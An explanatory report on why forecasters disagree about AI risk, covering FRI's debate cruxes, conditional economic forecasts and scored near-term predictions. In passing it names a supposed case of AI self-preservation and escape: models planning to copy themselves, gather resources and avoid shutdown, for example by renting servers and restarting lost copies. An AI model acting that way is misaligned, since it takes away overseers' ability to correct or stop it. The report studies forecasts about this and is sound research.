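A question can teach both sides a lot and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer should shrink the disagreement between two people. It measures disagreement by adding the KL divergence in both directions, which simplifies to

*D* = (*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*).

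The VOD is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer:

VOD = *D* now − [*p* × *D* if yes + (1 − *p*) × *D* if no].

The two people usually disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so *p* comes from the geometric mean of their odds.

The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median pair on this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

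| | Blake | Yael | Disagreement *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 0.493 |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 0.696 |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

Their combined chance of a "yes" is 22.2%, so the average disagreement afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is only about 5% less than now. A gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink by about one point.

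A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart. The gap is expected to narrow only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. Even that expectation depends on giving some weight to Blake's view of how likely a "yes" is. Under Yael's own 31.5% probability of a "yes", Yael's forecast should stay at 22.9% on average, as the martingale property requires. Blake's forecast would hardly move with either answer.

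The table gives the medians for several of the cruxes. A negative number in the last column means that the answer should increase disagreement.

| Question, for 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptics | Worth, as a share of an oracle: concerned / sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Major powers have declared war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0% | 2.11% |
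| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economy has grown at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| AI has solved a famous mathematics problem | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0% | −1.64% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers have halved their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% | −10.33% |

Economic growth and progress in mathematics hardly affected these forecasts, although both are popular topics in arguments about AI. The question about alignment researchers increases disagreement because both sides expect the answer to be "no", which would make concerned participants more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

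Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Kim, a sceptic, would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.02% to 5%, while Ume, in the concerned group, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought nobody would dare run such a test on a dangerous system, so a system that openly passed it would probably be safe. When FRI asked about world economic growth above 15% in a year by 2070, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that AI was powerful, and others as a sign that people could control it.

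The 2030 questions explained little of the disagreement. This could be partly because FRI never asked how people would respond to several surprises at once, and the effects of individual cruxes can't be added up because the cruxes overlap. Forecasters may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If a question mentions an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless technicality. The two might react the same way if they saw the same event happen.

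The answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast was that these would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. Small differences between cruxes therefore mean very little, especially with 11 people in each group.

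### The cruxes in late 2026

In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which the sceptics had thought twice as likely as the concerned group had. Both groups' earlier forecasts suggest that this should change their views on AI risk little. The concerned group's median risk forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't, and the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from the result.

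Another crux was whether AI would beat a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. AI systems have already caught up with superforecasters on one set of questions, so this now looks much more likely than the 33% and 19% the two groups gave it.

The most valuable cruxes will take longer to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can't find out what superforecasters think in 2030 until it surveys them then. A "yes" to the METR question could come before the deadline, but most of the expected agreement depends on a "no", which nobody can declare until the end of 2030. Even then, people may argue about the wording. A reader of FRI's summary asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" means renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting lost copies, or the far harder task of breaking into secure computing centres.

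### The next thousand years

The groups might also agree about the next few years but expect different things later. A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
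| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups' forecasts almost agree over a thousand years, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about timing. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

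Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as driving has despite years of work on self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. Three of the 11 sceptics said AI would never displace humans in this way. The question is also ambiguous. As a reader pointed out, a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests might count as displacement. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad.

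The agreement over a thousand years comes partly from combining very different outcomes. Before 2100, most of the harm that sceptics expected fell short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The two groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, at 32% and 1%, so they disagreed about the chance of mass death as well as whether anyone would survive it.

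The same survey is the study's best evidence on whether the concerned group was simply pessimistic. FRI asked about a future in which people use powerful AI widely, humanity survives without losing half its population, and typical life satisfaction is above 8 out of 10 (the median country scored about 5.7 in 2023). The median concerned participant gave this outcome a 38% chance by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 13.5%. Sceptics gave higher probabilities to middling life satisfaction (25.5%, against 10% for the concerned group) and to people developing powerful AI but not using it widely (20.4% against 4%).

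The concerned group expected both more disaster and more success. A belief that AI will change the world drastically can explain this more easily than a general tendency to expect bad outcomes. So the probability a person gives to catastrophe is a poor guide to whether they think AI will do more good than harm.

Some sceptics were concerned about the risk even though they gave it a low probability. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

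### Slow change or a more capable species

The remaining explanation is that the groups have different worldviews that go beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this throughout the discussions.

Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes time to spread, old technology survives longer than people predict, and people react when they see danger. Concerned participants started from the many large animal species that died out after humans arrived, because humans were more capable and wanted the same land and resources, even when they had nothing against the animals. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that humans will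 go on living safely beside something much cleverer.

People can at least investigate these starting points. One concerned participant lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of extinctions after humans appeared was less bleak than they had thought.

The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants were willing to rely on multi-step arguments, such as the one that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics replied that such theories usually fail in practice, citing the fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. They wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. That is a reasonable standard for most technologies, but Ume's point about testing applies here, since the most convincing demonstration might itself be the disaster. Concerned participants did accept that theories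 that sound convincing often fail.

A participant called Teshi noticed that the two sides also set up the calculation differently. Sceptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If that takes five things, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of extinction is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants asked what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If that takes four things, each with a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, and none of the individual steps looks unreasonable.

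Both calculations are valid, but at least one must have wrong inputs. Dividing the path to an outcome into more steps can easily make any outcome look unlikely, particularly if you forget that the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. A forecaster who normally uses one method could check their inputs by trying the other and seeing whether the answers match.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, also found that sceptics see the world as more resilient, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. This view resembles the primal belief that the world is safe, but FRI didn't give participants a questionnaire on primal beliefs. It inferred their worldviews from what they said about AI, so a person's worldview might explain their forecast or only be how they justify it.

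Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. They say in the original report that personality might also matter. Sceptics met more deadlines, which could mean that they were more conscientious, and early readers wondered whether the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI measured neither trait. Rosenberg and colleagues propose testing whether people who trust multi-step arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether those people make better or worse forecasts.

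## Conditional forecasts: separating the pace of AI from its effects

In the eight-week debate, worried and unworried forecasters agreed that AI would very likely outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but disagreed about what would happen next. Conditional forecasts can test whether this pattern is common. Researchers describe several levels of AI progress, then ask people how likely each level is and what would follow from it. If people still disagree about what would follow when they assume the same progress, they must disagree about something other than the pace of AI.

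### The economy under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for this made little difference.

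They described what AI might be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people can today:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
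- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios cover only what AI can do, so a forecaster could assume rapid progress and still expect companies to take decades to use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario.

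The table gives median forecasts, with policy researchers and employees of AI companies combined as "AI experts". Growth is the annual average over the five years up to each date. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It is now about 62%.

| Group | Growth to 2030: overall / if rapid | Growth to 2050: overall / if rapid | Participation in 2050: overall / if rapid |
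|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

It may seem odd that economists expect a lot of AI progress but growth of only 2.5%, barely above its recent rate. Their conditional forecasts explain it. They expect growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

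0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%.

If they doubled the probability of rapid progress and reduced the other two in proportion, the result would rise by only about 0.14 points. In their written reasons, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

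Rapid progress would still bring large changes. Growth of 3.5% would approach the 4.1% average of the postwar boom, and labor force participation hasn't been as low as 55% in modern records. Even with slow progress, economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, so Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too, so this isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect.

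Economists also expect rapid progress to raise the typical household's income in 2050 to $100,000, compared with about $92,000 if progress is slow. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. They forecast average life satisfaction of 6.5 out of 10 with rapid progress and 6.7 with slow progress.

### Why the order matters

Suppose forecaster A gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 4% growth if it comes. Forecaster B gives it a 40% chance and expects 10%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Their overall forecasts are

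A: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4%

B: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2%.

The two forecasts are 2.8 points apart. To see how much of this gap comes from different views on pace, you could replace A's probability with B's and change nothing else. A's forecast would rise to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8%, so pace would account for 0.4 points and effects for the remaining 2.4. But you could equally start by replacing A's growth figure with B's 10%. A's forecast would then rise to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%, so effects would account for 1.2 points and pace for the remaining 1.6.

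| | Due to pace | Due to effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the probability first | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Change the growth figure first | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Pace accounts for 14% of the disagreement in one order and 57% in the other. The answers differ because a higher chance of rapid progress matters more to someone who expects more growth from it. B's extra 20 percentage points of probability multiplied by B's extra 6 points of growth is 1.2 points, which result from both causes together. Averaging the two orders splits these points evenly between the causes, which is fair but arbitrary. Any estimate of how much of a disagreement is about AI's pace depends on a similar choice, even if it is unstated.

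### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues had far more than two forecasters, and each gave a range as well as a best guess, so they split the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If you repeatedly pick an economist at random, then a scenario using that economist's probabilities, then a growth rate from that economist's range for that scenario, the growth rates will vary for four reasons.

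Write *Y* for the growth rate, *I* for the economist and *S* for the scenario. Let *m* be the growth that economist *I* expects in scenario *S*, and *M* the average of *m* over everyone in that scenario. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, gives

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* given *S* and *I*)] + E[Var(*m* given *S*)] + Var(*M*),

where E means an average. The first term is economists' own uncertainty about growth when they know the scenario. The next is how much they disagree about growth in the same scenario, which is disagreement about effects. The last term comes from differences between the scenarios. Applying the same law to it again gives

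Var(*M*) = E[Var(*M* given *I*)] + Var(E[*M* given *I*]).

With only two scenarios, rapid and not rapid, this becomes simple. If *p* is an economist's probability of rapid progress and *g* is the difference in average growth between the two scenarios, then

Var(*M*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] × *g*² + Var(*p*) × *g*².

The part with *p*(1 − *p*) is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The part with Var(*p*) is disagreement about pace.

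| Forecast | Own uncertainty about growth etc. in a scenario | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists: growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists: participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Economists: participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
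| Economists: wealth of richest tenth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| AI experts: participation, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the variation in economists' forecasts comes from the uncertainty each economist acknowledges. Nearly all of the remaining variation, which is disagreement among them, is about AI's effects rather than its pace. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounts for more than 50 times as much variation as disagreement about pace.

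That ratio is too high, for two reasons. First, the method gives too much weight to disagreements about unlikely scenarios. Applied to A and B, who have no uncertainty of their own about growth, it puts disagreement at 2.4 about effects and 0.36 about pace, a ratio of almost 7 to 1. Averaging the two orders gave less than 2 to 1. The method weights the disagreement between 4% and 10% by the chance of rapid progress. But A and B also multiply those figures by a fairly low probability in their overall forecasts, so the disagreement affects those forecasts less.

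The other reason is that the researchers asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate, the method counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects, even though it comes from their views on pace. This could matter a lot, because the middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%.

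After a rough correction for both problems, effects still account for about six times as much of the variance in economists' overall growth forecasts for 2030 as pace does. The conclusion therefore holds for this group, though the gap is smaller than the table suggests. The researchers also had to drop forecasters whose answers implied an impossible negative variance, including more than a tenth of economists on some questions.

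Simpler evidence also supports this conclusion. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but both samples forecast growth of 2.5% to 2030.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economics.

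The extreme estimates fit this view well. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, starts from the 20% of US work tasks that AI can affect. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that doing so will cut the labour cost of each by 27%. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year from their model by assuming that AI will automate all work within 20 years. Acemoglu could accept all their equations and still reject the forecast, because he assumes much slower automation.

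The estimates in the middle fit less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu and didn't assume a far more powerful AI, but they read the evidence on each step differently and arrived at 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his figure. Some of the steps are also hard to classify as pace or effect. The share of tasks that companies can profitably automate depends partly on how cheap and reliable AI becomes. Karger and colleagues count cheapness and reliability as AI progress, whereas an economist might count them as adoption. Treating them as progress would shift some of the disagreement from effects to pace.

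A published model may not match its author's beliefs either. The 30-point estimate comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, but the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

The two studies can both be right, because they cover different people. Disagreement about the pace of AI affects growth forecasts only to the extent that forecasters expect pace to affect growth. The published shares imply that economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and on average they expect rapid progress to add about one point to growth by 2030. Multiplying the two gives a standard deviation of only 0.08 points in their growth forecasts. If they all expected 18% growth from rapid progress, the same disagreement about its probability would produce a standard deviation of more than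 a full point. So pace could be the main source of disagreement among people who think advanced AI would transform the economy, but a minor one among economists who doubt it.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. They also suspect that some forecasters stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

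Their scenarios also stop in 2030. Two people who assume rapid progress until then can still disagree about how much further AI will advance by 2050, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about effects. This may help explain why disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance in economists' participation forecasts for 2050, compared with 12% for 2030. Cunningham's explanation is therefore harder to rule out for 2050 than for 2030.

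### How unsure each forecaster is

Murphy and colleagues split the variation in LEAP's first three waves more simply. Across all the questions that let experts give a range, 49% of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

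An even split means that experts disagree with one another about as much as each is unsure of their own forecast. If their forecasts followed bell curves of equal width, an expert's 80% range would include a randomly chosen colleague's best guess about 63% of the time. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, where only 16% of the variation is disagreement, the figure would be about 96%. Many experts would therefore not be very surprised if a colleague's different best guess turned out to be right.

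The even split doesn't show whether LEAP's experts disagree about pace or effects, because Murphy and colleagues didn't divide the variation by scenario.

### Catastrophe in a slow world and a fast one

In Wave 9 of LEAP, held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about major risks under the slow and rapid scenarios. One was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

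| Median expert forecast | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and experts expected them to more than double even if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Whatever the pace, the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put that chance at 70%, and the median member of the public put it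 at 35%.

The pace of AI progress affects these forecasts much more than it affects forecasts of economic growth. Going from slow to rapid progress raises the odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 about 5.4-fold. The worried and unworried groups in FRI's debate differed by far more than that. If Ana were certain of rapid progress, Ben were certain of slow progress, and both accepted the median expert's view of what would follow, Ana's odds would be 5.4 times Ben's. Her actual odds are 208 times his. The comparison is loose because the debate asked about a more extreme catastrophe, but different expectations for AI by 2030 don't seem able to explain most of that gap.

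METR and FRI found a similar pattern in a small pilot survey. They asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%.

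Experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what would follow. The questions covered extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. Experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every event, and superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar factors, so the gap remained. The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance.

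Experts also expect faster progress to bring greater benefits, such as longer lives. To offset the extra 8 percentage points of risk by 2100, someone who values a catastrophe at −100 would need rapid progress to bring 8 more units of benefit than slow progress, while someone who values it at −1,000 would need about 80 more.

### What else "effects" includes

Differences in worldview may explain some of the disagreement that remains when people assume the same AI progress. Karger and colleagues found some support for this in the economists' written reasons, which relied more on general beliefs about history and institutions than on the details of each scenario. In Wave 9, some forecasters expected early disasters to make governments act before a catastrophe could kill 10% of people. This resembles the belief in a resilient world that FRI found among the sceptics in its debate.

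But economists can also disagree because they use different theories. One might think that people will always want human nurses and teachers, which would limit how much AI can add to growth, while another expects machines to replace them. They could investigate that question without settling whether the world is generally resilient. They can also disagree because each knows things the other doesn't. One may have watched a hospital take ten years to replace its record system, while the other has studied software companies.

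Forecasters may also read the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the rapid scenario's description most often imagined faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. In METR's survey, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people across most kinds of work, but superforecasters were split on this. Some of their disagreement about effects may therefore come from different assumptions about how capable the AI in the question is.

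The probabilities of the scenarios can be unclear too. In LEAP's first wave, experts gave rapid progress 23% on average, but FRI had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. The figure is not necessarily the scenario's probability, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would also answer 23%. In a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader credits the blogger titotal with explaining the error and notes that FRI revised its report.

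Researchers could separate some of these causes by describing the scenarios in more detail, letting forecasters exchange what they know, and then asking again. To test for a general belief in slow change, they could also ask the same people how quickly an unrelated technology, such as cheap fusion power, would change the economy.

Nobody will be able to check most of the conditional forecasts, because at most one of the three scenarios will best match reality in 2030. The economists estimate, on average, an 86% chance that it won't be the rapid one, in which case nobody can score their forecasts of what rapid progress would do.

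## Near-term results: what scored predictions say about long-run ones

Some forecasts about AI have already come due. Participants in the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them that year. Those 38 questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology as well as AI.

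Four of the questions were about tests of AI ability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects), QuALITY (reading long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

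| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours the experts' view of AI's pace. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but that figure assumes the results are independent, and the same improvements in language models probably explain all of them. Treated as a single piece of evidence, the results favour the experts by a factor of about 3. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

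If superforecasters underestimated AI because they expect the world to change slowly, they should have expected slow progress in other technologies too. They did expect less progress in green technology than the experts did, and their forecasts were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Since expecting slow change led to worse forecasts for AI but better ones for green technology, these results don't show whether it is a good rule for new technology in general.

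Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters did about equally well. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and these rules handle both well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

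FRI found no correlation between this accuracy and participants' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, but it could have missed a weak one. Even with all 169 participants, it would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. Luck also plays a large part in a score based on 38 questions, which makes any real link harder to detect. Still, these results don't support the claim that more accurate forecasters are more or less worried about catastrophe.

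The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### A worried group's forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when very advanced AI will arrive. Most of the 421 respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030.

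Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how often it did.

| Measure, end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
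| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The forecasts for the five tests of ability were good, and their ranges were about as wide as they should have been. The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

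The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to care about AI far more than it did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives those forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time.

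These people underestimated near-term biological risk, partly because they didn't expect AI to help beginners much. That is slight evidence that their worry doesn't come from general gloominess, which might have led them to exaggerate near-term dangers. But no comparable group of optimists answered the same questions, and the ratings depend on OpenAI's judgment as well as on its models.

Respondents who expected AI to surpass people at everything by 2030 were no better at forecasting AI test scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. This makes sense if some people expect a long wait because they think test scores reveal little about real work. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that such AI is decades away, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects it much sooner.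 They disagree partly over how much test scores mean, so correct forecasts of the scores can't show which of them is right.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

AI's progress in mathematics has surprised forecasters more than almost any other outcome. In August and September 2025, FRI asked its LEAP panel whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave a chance of 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less.

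Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/25), which gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost exactly the same as these. In effect, the median expert expected AI to solve these problems through 2030 at about the same rate as mathematicians had.

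AI solved two of them in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). OpenAI had set some groups of AI agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to disprove it, and the agents looking for a disproof succeeded. As Scientific American explains, the equations sometimes make a fluid's speed infinite, which can't happen in nature.

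Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Alpöge worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said often "outpaced" him, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

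Here is how the 2030 forecasts score if this counts as a success, and how they would score if it didn't.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the hopeful quarter of experts, at least) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% (the doubtful quarter, at most) | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The mathematics is settled, but FRI's question is still open. Under the rules Murphy and colleagues give, a "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI found a solution or that people did with substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. If the institute makes no such report, the answer is "no".

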